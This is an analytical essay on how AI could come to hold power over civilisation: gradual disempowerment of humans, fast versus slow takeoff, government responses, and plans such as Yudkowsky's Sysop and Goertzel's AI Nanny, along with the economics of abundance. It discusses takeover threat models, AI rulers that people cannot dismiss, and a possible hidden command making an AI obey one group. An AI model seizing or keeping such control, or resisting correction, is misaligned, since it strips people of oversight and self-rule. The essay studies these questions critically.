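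The process might begin with a company that uses AI to answer letters and check invoices. The AI does this well, so the company lets it choose suppliers, then set prices, then decide where to invest. A competitor that insists on human approval for each decision is slower and loses business. As more companies do this, people earn less from work and have less to spend, so what they want has less influence on what the economy produces, even though each manager made a sensible choice.

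The same could happen to governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them, and eventually even for knowing what the law is. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on taxes from their wages. If machines staff the army and the offices, a general strike does little harm, and there are no soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

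Culture has been tied to human welfare in a similar way. A society whose customs left its people unable to work or raise children would tend to lose out to its neighbours. If machines did the work, ideas that harm people could spread while doing little to weaken the societies that adopt them. AI could also produce most of the films, news and conversation that shape what people believe and want.

The three changes reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, governments write the rules for companies, and culture affects what voters and customers will accept. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of influence could be irreversible. It would be a poor basis for the post-scarcity scenario even if production were enormous, because people would have lost the influence they need to redirect the economy towards human needs.

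Critics dispute almost every step. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that humans would still own companies, land and other capital. Income that no longer went to workers would go to owners, and aligned AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could make so many copies that competition drove those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax them. Humans as a group would then stay far richer than AI, although a small minority might hold most of the wealth.

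This reply depends heavily on property rights. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends and loses her shares has no other way to support herself. She has to rely on the state to protect her property at a time when the state no longer needs her. The notes are therefore more convincing about what happens to humans as a group than to most individuals.

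A related objection is that some people would surely keep control. A few governments and companies lead the field, and only dozens of people run them. If alignment works, these people will have truthful AI advisers far more intelligent than themselves, who can warn them if they are about to lose power. They are also few enough to reach an agreement with each other. On this view, gradual delegation to AI leaves a small elite in power unless the AI is misaligned. The notes include a guess that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

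But someone can hold an office without having its power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, and the king has no say in how the government spends it. Similarly, AI that serves a ministry might protect the ministry's budget and procedures while successive ministers sign whatever it puts in front of them. The history of the monarchy also gives the critics some support, because people who have real power and can see that they are losing it usually resist. English kings noticed that they were losing their powers. Parliament fought a civil war against one and executed him, and another fled the country.

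Delegation might also be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a better and well-meaning system could be a grave mistake. A patient loses nothing important by letting a good surgeon decide how to operate, unless she can never dismiss the surgeon or everyone who could judge the surgeon's work has retired. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to accept correction, would solve the problem. But corrigibility would help only if some human still had the authority to correct the system and a good reason to use that authority on other people's behalf.

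David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, expects trouble even if the technical problem of alignment is solved. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people whose only income was a payment from the state might have to become full-time activists, since lobbying would be their only way to get more. They would also be competing for resources that could support millions of virtual beings with more appealing characters than theirs. They would depend on the state's goodwill while having little to offer it or withhold from it.

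Because the process is slow, people have time to respond, which they might not have in a sudden takeover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* even suggests leaving most of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. But Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that public bodies which treat human judgement as a wasteful delay will lose the staff who know how to exercise it. A planning office that had used AI for twenty years might still have the legal right to take back its decisions, but no staff able to make them. Sahoo supports the argument with a simulation, which shows what follows from his assumptions but does not test them against any real institution.

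*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues on sociological grounds that people in these scenarios are too passive. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the process worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have usually led to conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

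Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could produce strikes, new political parties or bans long before AI could do so. He calls a disruption caused by the expected approach of advanced AI a "social singularity".

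This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people do nothing, but resistance does not always succeed. Workers have the most power to stop automation while employers still need them, which is when the danger seems furthest away. Once machines can do their jobs, more people may be angry, but a strike will cost their employers much less.

### Would one system win?

The first two routes work best if one system or project gets far ahead of the others. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether this would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve itself until it surpassed the rest of the world, a scenario called a local takeoff. Hanson expected many organisations to improve together by trading with and learning from one another.

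Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its best improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. Engelbart had seen the importance of computers years before almost everyone else, yet his team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that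 good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools lacked a crucial ability, because they helped people work but didn't improve the human brains that designed them. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own designer. Yudkowsky thought a better comparison was the arrival of human intelligence, which let one species dominate the planet while chimpanzees, with brains built from much the same parts, had no chance to catch up.

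Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a race finishes ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added others. A large lead is more likely if earlier wins help a competitor win again, if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if whoever reaches a resource first can easily defend it. It is less likely if competitors need one another's products, use similar designs, or can find out what the others are doing. Hanson thought that differences in how easily information leaked explained much of history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread with far less inequality between competitors, because by then information leaked much more easily.

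Nearly two decades later, the path to advanced AI looks more like the one Hanson expected. Several companies compete, most of them with versions of the same basic design, and none has kept its tools secret until it could dominate the economy. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score of 53 on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). By the end of the month, Anthropic had a newer model that scored 58. Since this lead opened within weeks, a competitor could presumably close it just as quickly.

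But this evidence predates the point at which Yudkowsky expected the race to change. His claim concerned an AI that could redesign itself without much human help, and the companies' present systems still depend on people for much of their research. Public scores also leave out any system that a company keeps for its own use, as UberTool would have done. And a close race today could still produce a single winner if the explosion is fast enough. In the earlier example, a six-month lag was barely noticeable at one doubling a year but became a 64-fold gap at one doubling a month.

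Hanson's other conditions have opposing effects. AI companies rely on many of the same chip suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to get far ahead. But earlier success helps a company win again, because it can spend the income on more computing power and use its best AI for research. The overall effect depends mostly on how quickly followers can copy leaders' discoveries compared with how quickly leaders make new ones. If copying takes three months, an explosion that lasts three years will probably produce several powerful systems, while one that lasts three weeks will be over before followers can catch up.

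One agency could also end up in charge without winning the race if the leaders merged their projects for fear of losing, much as Good imagined America and Russia doing with their machines. Having several competing systems would not necessarily leave people in control, because competition drives the gradual route. A world with twenty equally capable AI companies would be safer from a coup by any one of them, but each company would be under more pressure to remove human approval from its decisions.

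### What governments have done

Governments have so far done more to build up the leading companies than to limit their power. Jedlička describes an American "tech-industrial complex" of large technology companies, investors, research organisations and government agencies. He writes that the present US administration regards this network as critical to American leadership in AI and to military dominance. China's government is also putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. As long as each country fears the other's industry, it has a reason to want its own to be strong, and therefore concentrated.

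In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Measures like these could make it harder for a chief executive to secretly instruct an AI to serve him personally, which is one way a company project could turn into a dictatorship. But the accord is voluntary, and a company on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage would have the strongest reasons to ignore it.

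A few days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A direct channel could help each government tell an accident from an attack. It could also make the foreign threats in Forethought's argument more effective, since a government can deter a rival only if it knows what the rival is doing and can make its own intentions clear. The announced terms do not limit how far ahead either country may get.

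In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge may help the government see what companies are building, which it needs to know before it can step in. It also brings the industry closer to the security services, which is the direction Carvalho warned about.

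## Plans for reorganising civilisation after the takeover

Whoever gained control of civilisation would still have to decide how to run it. Good suggested little more than a single advisory machine under the United Nations. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan covered the steps by which a friendly superintelligence would rebuild the world, the rights people would have afterwards, and how to divide up the planets. Other writers have kept the goal of abundance but disagreed about who should rule, for how long, and what people could refuse.

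### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

The plan begins with the Transition Guide, an AI that is friendly to humans and intelligent enough to affect the world in ways no group of humans could. It would first decide whether to use its power and whether to acquire more. Yudkowsky thought it should become as intelligent and powerful as possible, as fast as possible, though he admitted that this depended on his belief that power corrupts only humans.

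Yudkowsky expected the Guide to build a Sysop or turn itself into one. "Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who runs a computer system and decides what its users may do. The Sysop would work like an operating system for the physical world. Just as an operating system checks whether a program has permission to change a file, the Sysop would check people's wishes and carry them out unless they would harm someone against that person's will. In Yudkowsky's example, a man could do anything he liked with his own property, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error.

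If the intelligence explosion was fast, Yudkowsky expected four steps:

1. The Guide develops nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, by the quickest route available.
2. It builds a Sysop or becomes one.
3. The Sysop spreads tiny machines across the Earth.
4. It offers everyone a choice. They can upload, which means moving their minds onto computers, and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, or they can stay on Earth, perhaps only while they think about it.

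The world's population was roughly six billion at the time. People's wealth would not affect the offer, since a friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology would not need their money.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to solve protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids takes its shape, could soon develop nanotechnology by ordering custom DNA from one laboratory and having another turn it into proteins. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein shapes, but molecular factories have not followed. This suggests that the first step is harder than he thought, though it does not show that his route is impossible, because predicting a shape is easier than designing a working machine.

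People would be given a choice only after the Sysop's machines had reached every part of the Earth, so they could refuse uploading but not the Sysop. Yudkowsky used "pedestrians" for people who preferred to remain human and live with twentieth-century technology. The Sysop would leave them alone as far as it could, but it would still stop someone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment it.

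He thought it would be fair to leave the Earth to the pedestrians if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. The Earth has about 0.22 per cent of the mass of the planets, so about 13 million of the six billion people would have to stay. If the Sun's mass counts too, 18,000 would be enough.

### Why one system rather than many

Yudkowsky compared his plan with *Diaspora*, a 1998 novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as uploads in many independent communities. He asked why such a world would stay peaceful and thought it would go wrong whether advanced technology favoured attack or defence.

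If attack is easier than defence, a single hostile AI could destroy everyone else. Suppose new superintelligences keep appearing, each in charge of its own community. Yudkowsky compared this process to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Even if each superintelligence has only a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is 63 per cent among 100 of them and over 99 per cent among 500.

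If defence is easier than attack, the communities are safe from one another, but outsiders can't rescue the people inside them. A ruler could create trillions of people to torture, and nobody outside could stop it. A Sysop underneath all the communities would prevent both conquest and torture.

The card argument assumes that an aggressor usually wins. A hundred established superintelligences might defeat one hostile newcomer, just as countries sometimes join forces against an invader. The choice of a single Sysop is also permanent. A 1 per cent chance that it is hostile is much better than a 63 per cent chance of meeting an aggressor, but nobody would be left to oppose a hostile Sysop. The argument about torture does not depend on aggressors winning, but it applies equally to a cruel Sysop.

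Yudkowsky did not think threats of retaliation would keep many systems at peace. When a correspondent proposed mutually assured destruction instead of a Sysop, he answered in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* that it "won't work for nano and it sure won't work for Minds." Deterrence fails if an attacker can destroy its victim's ability to retaliate, but it is unknown whether future weapons could do this.

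Wei Dai (2002), in *RE: Post Singularity Earth*, listed four possible outcomes: a single superintelligence, a "happy family" of superintelligences that are friendly to one another, violent competition, and competition that stays peaceful, perhaps because defence is much easier than attack. He had seen no convincing argument that any one was more likely than the others. A happy family would avoid both of Yudkowsky's problems, but only if it could ensure that every new member shared its values. A group with that much control over new minds would already be doing much of what a Sysop does.

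Yudkowsky did not want humans to do this work. He argued in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* that control over all matter was too much power for any group of people, because even benevolent humans are "just not that smart". He also thought that any such system humans designed would be easy to break into.

Still, Yudkowsky did not claim that the Guide would have to choose a Sysop. The Guide, rather than its programmers, would decide, using its basic values and whatever facts it discovered. If it found that no single entity could be trusted with power, or that people's hatred of living under a Sysop would outweigh the suffering a Sysop prevented, it would leave civilisation divided into independent communities. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the Sysop scenario his prediction, which depended on his picture of reality. This concession makes the plan difficult to argue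 against, since any good objection to the Sysop becomes a reason for the Guide to choose something else, but it also makes everything depend on the Guide's judgement.

Yudkowsky also challenged critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger (2001), writing in the same thread, asked whether someone could take their own computing matter and leave for good, and whether the users could agree unanimously to get rid of the Sysop. Yudkowsky replied that people could leave if a catastrophe broke the arrangement and the alternative was extinction, even though torture might then return to the universe. He did not say whether they could dismiss a Sysop that was working properly.

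### Dividing up the Solar System

A computer might copy an uploaded person as easily as a file, and Yudkowsky saw that this could quickly turn abundance into poverty. Suppose the Sysop redivided the Solar System equally whenever a new person appeared. If a woman copied herself, and her copies did the same, there would be about 8.6 billion of her after 33 doublings. If there were still six billion other people, she and her copies would be entitled to 59 per cent of the Solar System.

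To prevent this, Yudkowsky proposed dividing the available mass once, among the people alive at the time of the singularity, and tracking who owned it from then on. The planets have a total mass of about 2.67 × 10^27 kg. Split among six billion people, that is about 4.45 × 10^17 kg each, roughly the mass of a ball of rock 70 kilometres across.

The woman and her copies would now have only her original share. If each of them needs 1,000 kg, an illustrative figure, the share can support 4.45 × 10^14 people. There would be about 2.8 × 10^14 of them after 48 doublings and 5.6 × 10^14 after 49, so the share would run out during the 49th. That would take about 1,200 years at one doubling every 25 years, or about two days at one an hour. Yudkowsky joked about people reproducing themselves into poverty within three seconds, which would require about 16 doublings a second.

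Fixed shares would protect the woman's neighbours, but another ten doublings would leave each of her descendants with less than a kilogram. Yudkowsky therefore added a rule called Minimum Living Space. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would first have to give that citizen enough matter, energy and computing power to live on. In the example, the Sysop would stop the copying partway through the 49th doubling.

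He left the size of the minimum open. It could be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or only until mining probes came back from Alpha Centauri. A higher minimum would greatly improve the lives of the poorest citizens while only slightly reducing the number of doublings. Raising it a thousandfold, to a million kilograms, would mean about ten fewer doublings before the limit.

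The rule also allows enormous inequality. A neighbour who never had children would own about 445 trillion times as much as a descendant living at the minimum. That descendant could not have a child without getting more matter from somebody else. A baby born just before the division would receive a full share, while one born the next day might receive only the minimum. The rule applies when somebody creates a citizen, so it does not settle whether that citizen could later sell or gamble away what she needs to live on.

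Finding more matter would only delay the point at which somebody has to limit how fast people multiply. Including the Sun would increase each share about 750-fold, enough for only nine or ten more doublings. Yudkowsky suggested that new computing power might become available faster than anyone could copy themselves, but this cannot last if the population keeps doubling at regular intervals. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space that people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Ten years of expansion opens up at most eight times as much space as five years, whereas a population that doubles every year grows 32-fold in the extra five years.

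### The cost of watching everyone

The Sysop would need computing power to enforce its rules, and critics doubted that this would leave much for people to use. When Eugen Leitl raised this objection on a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) answered "show me the numbers" in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*. Leitl (2002) replied in the same thread with a rough argument.

He assumed that a mature civilisation uses all its matter and energy, so whatever the Sysop used would be unavailable to its citizens. Citizens might live about a million times faster than people do now, and the Sysop would have to judge their actions at that speed. Signals would take minutes or hours to cross such a civilisation, too long for one central supervisor, so each citizen would probably need a separate warden. The warden would have to be cleverer than the person it watched, or that person could outwit it. The wardens would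 also have to exchange large amounts of data to keep their decisions consistent. Since an action may cause harm only minutes or years later, each warden would need a model of the whole world to predict the consequences.

Leitl concluded that supervision could hardly take much less than 90 per cent of all resources. He called this an off-the-cuff estimate, and he did not calculate it from the separate costs.

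Yudkowsky (2002) replied the same day that the Sysop would not need to do most of the work Leitl had described. Harming another person would require using that person's property, so the Sysop would notice the attempt. It would not have to predict the future perfectly, and it would never change people's desires to stop them wanting to do harm. Leitl had listed such changes among the most demanding parts of the job, and Yudkowsky called them "pure evil".

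He also thought that even losing 90 per cent of the resources would hardly matter. Citizens might have 10^51 bytes of computing capacity instead of 10^52, which he thought would feel more like a loss of 2 per cent. That is roughly how much the exponent falls, so he was in effect assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of resources. This may be reasonable for one person, who would barely notice the difference between two such large computers. But if each person needs a fixed amount of computing power, a tenth of the resources can support only a tenth as many people. A population that kept doubling would reach its limit just over three doublings sooner.

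Yudkowsky's answer about property works for a burglar or a man with a laser, but less well for the torturer who was one of his main reasons for wanting a Sysop, because the torturer uses only his own computer. The Minimum Living Space rule might help, since it would make each victim a citizen with property of her own. But the Sysop would first have to inspect what people ran on their private computers to discover that a program was a person. This is much closer to the surveillance Leitl described.

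Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, argued that the Sysop, like an enlightened despot, could not know what everyone wants. To know enough, it would have to process about as much information as the rest of society. As society became more complex, the Sysop would have to grow with it, until civilisation either stopped growing or spent most of its resources monitoring itself. Sandberg added that no finite amount of computation could identify every threat, so the Sysop would have to either allow some unknown risks or confine people to things it had already found safe.

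Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, replied that the cost would be more like that of electricity or government (Atkins 2001). He argued that the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent citizen, and that once it had examined something new it could store the result. He compared it to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain abuses without limiting what people build on top of it. He added that the institute had removed almost all references to the Sysop from its website and now spoke of the Transition Guide.

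Stored results would save work when people did the same things repeatedly, but would help less with new combinations. A thousand technologies that are each harmless alone can form 499,500 pairs, any of which might be dangerous. Sandberg preferred a society with no supervisor, in which disasters would sometimes happen and people would develop defences against them. Atkins regarded that as gambling, because billions of people would have far greater powers than anyone has now.

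### A temporary ruler

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a temporary ruler less powerful than a Sysop. His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would prevent disasters while people worked out how to create a good singularity, and within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI.

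Goertzel argued that people cannot stop technology from advancing, that it will let small groups do more and more damage, and that governments will be unable to keep up. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI whose goals stayed friendly as it rewrote itself. He admitted that he found the idea odious, but he felt the same about government and thought both were necessary.

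The Nanny would have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers. It would also prevent the development of technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

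This last restriction would give people a collective right of refusal that Yudkowsky's plan does not guarantee, but it would not protect minorities. If a strong majority means two thirds, the Nanny could go ahead even with something that 60 per cent of people opposed. Goertzel also did not rank the goals. If three quarters of humanity wanted the Nanny to step down after 50 years, its inhibition against defying them would conflict with its duty to keep order until a more intelligent AI was ready to take over. Goertzel wanted it to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals, but he accepted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He wrote only "Oops" about the possibility that someone might discover a fatal flaw after people had switched the Nanny on.

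To install a Nanny, either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now, or one group would have to impose it on everyone else. That group could build in a secret command that made the Nanny obey them alone. Goertzel thought an open, international and democratic project would make such a command less likely. He also suggested that the developers would be afraid to add one, because anyone who suspected them might torture them for the password.

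The entry *Nanny AI*, on the forum GreaterWrong, reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel's limits on self-improvement would avoid at least the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigns itself. But even a Nanny that never became more intelligent would need to know which deaths are involuntary and what billions of people would object to if they understood it, which is hard for any AI that rules people.

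The Nanny's rule might also last longer than planned. Goertzel suggested restarting it for another couple of centuries if people had not solved the hard problems by then. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, allows for a Nanny that prevents a singularity forever. Goertzel hoped to make several copies of himself after the Nanny's rule ended, with some staying much as he was and others merging with far more powerful minds. People who did this would soon need something like Yudkowsky's property rule.

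### Who else might rule

Ariel Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised twelve futures from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In five of them, AI either replaces humans or never reaches superintelligence. The other seven differ in who has the final say, and therefore in what people can refuse:

| Scenario | Who has the final say | What people can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that openly runs society | Not its strict rules, though most people approve of them |
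| Protector god | An AI that hides its existence | Not its help, since many people doubt that it exists |
| Gatekeeper | An AI that acts only to prevent another superintelligence | Most things, but not the limit on technology |
| Enslaved god | The humans who control a confined AI | Whatever those humans allow |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI that keeps some humans | Almost nothing |
| Libertarian utopia | Owners, within a system of property rights | Any trade, if they can live without it |
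| Egalitarian utopia | Nobody in particular, since there is no private property | Paid work, because everyone has a guaranteed income |

Tegmark's benevolent dictator comes closest to the Sysop. It divides the Earth into sectors with different laws, so someone who dislikes a strictly religious sector can move to another. In every sector, it forbids people to harm one another, make weapons, escape its surveillance or build a rival superintelligence. Disease, poverty and crime have disappeared, but Tegmark still expects some people to be unhappy because they want more children than they are allowed, find their lives hollow or resent having no say in humanity's future.

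The enslaved god is more like Forethought's AI project that becomes a world government. It could produce as much wealth as the dictator, but its human controllers would decide whether anyone else received it.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes another takeover followed by abundance. In "Singularia", one of its futures, AI systems no longer need people to supply data, hardware or energy. The systems treat humans as benevolent gods would and give them unlimited material abundance, either because people designed the systems carefully or simply because the systems came from humans. Aaronson and Barak present this as a possible world and offer no plan for reaching it. If the AI's kindness was an accident, people would have no particular reason to expect it to last.

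Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, rejects the idea of one AI in charge. In a post reproduced in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things" that integrates with existing human macro-systems* (2025), he objects to the common picture of AI as a "Sand God" or, in Tegmark's phrase, a separate species. Like Richard Danzig, he thinks AI is alien only in the way a stock market or a government office is. If that is right, advanced AI would join the institutions people already have, and there might be no single moment when anybody took over.

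Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* offers a decentralised alternative. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts efficiently by bargaining if their rights are clear and bargaining takes little time, effort or money.

Suppose a workshop owner gains $50 by working at night, and the noise costs each of ten neighbours $8. If the owner has a right to make noise, the neighbours can pay him $60 to stop, and everyone is better off than if he had kept working. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, he would have to pay them at least $80 for permission to earn $50, so he closes for the night. But if organising the neighbours' payment to the owner costs each of them $5, the total of $50 is more than the $30 that they and the owner would together gain from the deal. AI agents that negotiated for a few cents would make the deal worthwhile,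 and might do the same for conflicts that involve millions of people.

Bargaining on this scale would require more than cheap negotiators. According to *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, the parties must also understand the world and their own interests, bargain efficiently, and have trustworthy technology that assures them, without exposing private information, that others will keep their promises. The paper also points out that Coase's theorem does not make the outcome fair. In the example, the workshop is quiet at night whoever has the right, but the neighbours are $60 poorer if they have to buy the quiet.

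Under this arrangement people could refuse any particular deal, which is more freedom than a Sysop or a Nanny would give them. They would still depend on somebody to enforce agreements, and a company with far more capable AI than anyone else might break its promises. They would also need something to bargain with. The right to refuse offers would not feed a person who had no property and whose work a machine could do more cheaply.

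## What would become abundant and what would stay scarce

Yudkowsky's Sysop, Goertzel's Nanny and Krier's bargaining agents would all need an economy in which machines do most of the work. Such an economy could make many things extremely cheap, but others would stay scarce no matter who was in charge, either because nobody can make more of them or because people want them because they are rare.

### How automation lowers prices

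The popular argument is that robots need no sleep, breaks or pensions, so supply rises, the cost of labour falls toward zero, and prices fall with it. Eurasia Review's *Humans Would Have To Adapt To A World Of Abundance* gives this as the reasoning behind predictions by Elon Musk and others that money could become largely irrelevant within a decade or so.

A more careful version traces the cost of a good back through its suppliers. Suppose a washing machine costs $100. Of that, $40 goes to wages at the factory, $10 to rent and profit, and $50 to parts and equipment. If the suppliers at every earlier stage divide their income in the same way, wages make up $80 of the price in total, and rent and profit $20. If robots that cost almost nothing to run replaced only the workers in the final factory, the price would fall to about $60. If machines did all the work at every stage, including in the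 mines and the robot factories, the price could fall to $20 or less.

No industry has yet automated its entire supply chain. The economist Philip Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that owners of capital receive only about half of the value of American computers and electronics, counting the whole supply chain. Workers along the chain still add much of the value, even in such a highly automated industry. Trammell expects a qualitative change once machines can run an entire chain.

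Machines that make machines also become cheaper. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia chip that cost around $60,000, partly because so few factories could make it. Korinek was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the price of work will fall to the cost of the energy and computing it takes, wherever machines can measure its quality. People would still pay for somebody to check the result and insure them against mistakes. An AI might draft a contract for a few cents, but a company that wanted to rely on it would also have to pay for the checking and insurance.

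But prices may not fall steadily. Patel points out that an H100, another Nvidia chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although much better chips exist. AI models have become more capable, so each chip can do more valuable work. Even when factories make more of a good, its price can rise if demand grows faster than supply.

Laws can also keep prices high. Korinek notes that patents make some life-saving treatments too expensive for many people, although the treatments cost almost nothing to produce. Patents exist to reward inventors, and he suggests reconsidering them if AI greatly speeds up invention. Whoever controlled civilisation could remove this kind of scarcity by changing the law, but could not make land less scarce that way.

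### Why prices would not disappear

Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, so a good can be abundant and still be scarce in this sense. Korinek finds this definition useful because a positive price reflects a trade-off. For example, a hundred million dollars spent on training an AI system cannot also relieve hunger in Africa. He expects such trade-offs to remain however productive the economy becomes, because even very cheap robots and chips will have more than one possible use.

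He also argues that relative prices are what matter. Suppose the price of a robot falls from ten acres of land to one. Land is now ten times as expensive in terms of robots, so not everything can become cheaper relative to everything else. Korinek thinks that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

This argument is a good answer to people who think money and prices will become obsolete, but it doesn't show that anyone will lack what they need. Table salt has a price, but hardly anybody in a rich country worries about affording it. Whether the remaining scarcity would cause hardship depends on which goods are scarce and how much they cost relative to people's incomes.

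### Four kinds of goods

What happens to the price of a good depends largely on what stops people from having more of it:

| Kind of good | What limits it | Likely change in price relative to other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible goods, such as clothes, medicines and robots | Machines, energy and materials | Falls sharply once machines run the whole supply chain |
| Fixed resources, such as land and mineral deposits | Nature | Rises if people or firms have more to spend on them |
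| Positional goods, such as an original painting or the best seat in a theatre | Other people must go without | Rises with the wealth of the people competing for them |
| Goods valued for their human origin, such as live music or a friendly nurse | The number of people and the hours they have | Uncertain, because people may want them more or lose interest |

Many things people buy would be part abundant and part scarce. A house consists of a building, which robots could put up cheaply, and a plot of land, which they could not make.

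An opinion piece in Fair Observer recalls that in 1879 the American writer Henry George asked why poverty had deepened in the most advanced cities although railways, telegraphs and factories had made workers far more productive. He answered that landowners captured the gains as rent because the supply of land was fixed.

Automation need not have this effect. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a fixed resource such as land, and a third good that stands for everything else. Total rent on the fixed resource is

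pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Here S is the amount of the fixed resource and p its price, X is the amount of the automated good and q its price, and M is the economy's supply of other resources. The ratio β/γ measures how strongly people want the fixed resource compared with everything else. Rent therefore rises only if total spending on the automated good falls, leaving more to spend on land.

Suppose M is 100, β and γ are equal, and people spend 40 on automated goods. Rent is then 60. Suppose the price of automated goods then falls by 99 per cent. If people buy 50 times as many, they spend 20 on them, and rent rises to 80. If they buy 150 times as many, they spend 60, and rent falls to 40.

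When everyone in the model is alike, whether rent rises or falls depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. Rent rises if each doubling of the quantity cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half, and falls if the cut is smaller. Song used AI extensively in the derivations, and according to the paper, its proofs still need a final check by hand. But the rent equation follows quickly from the assumption that people split their remaining money between land and other things in a fixed ratio.

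Food and other basic goods probably belong to the first case, since people can eat only so much. Imas points out in *What will be scarce?* that farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Americans eat more than they did, yet food takes a smaller share of their income. Abundant basic goods would therefore tend to make land more expensive, because people would have more money left over to bid for it.

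Demand for positional goods is harder to satisfy with more production. Machines can copy the *Mona Lisa* almost perfectly, but people will still care which one Leonardo painted. If every bidder for a famous painting becomes ten times as rich and their tastes stay the same, the same person will probably buy it for about ten times as much.

In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others would be excluded from getting it. The product was the same, the participants were anonymous, and chance decided who was excluded, so people were not offering more to show off or because they took exclusion as a sign of quality. The experiments show that people want a product more when some others can't have it, but they don't measure how much of a rich society's income would be spent on that desire.

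Philip Trammell describes a related group of "contest goods" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People buy these goods, such as weapons, marketing and legal services, to beat a rival. If AI let both sides in a lawsuit use a hundred times as much legal work, neither would necessarily have a better chance of winning. Cheap automation could produce far more of these goods without making anyone better off.

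### What people would pay for a human

Korinek expects that some demand for human workers will remain in childcare, therapy, sport, the arts and religion. A football fan may not care how well a robot plays, and a believer may think only someone with a soul can perform a religious rite.

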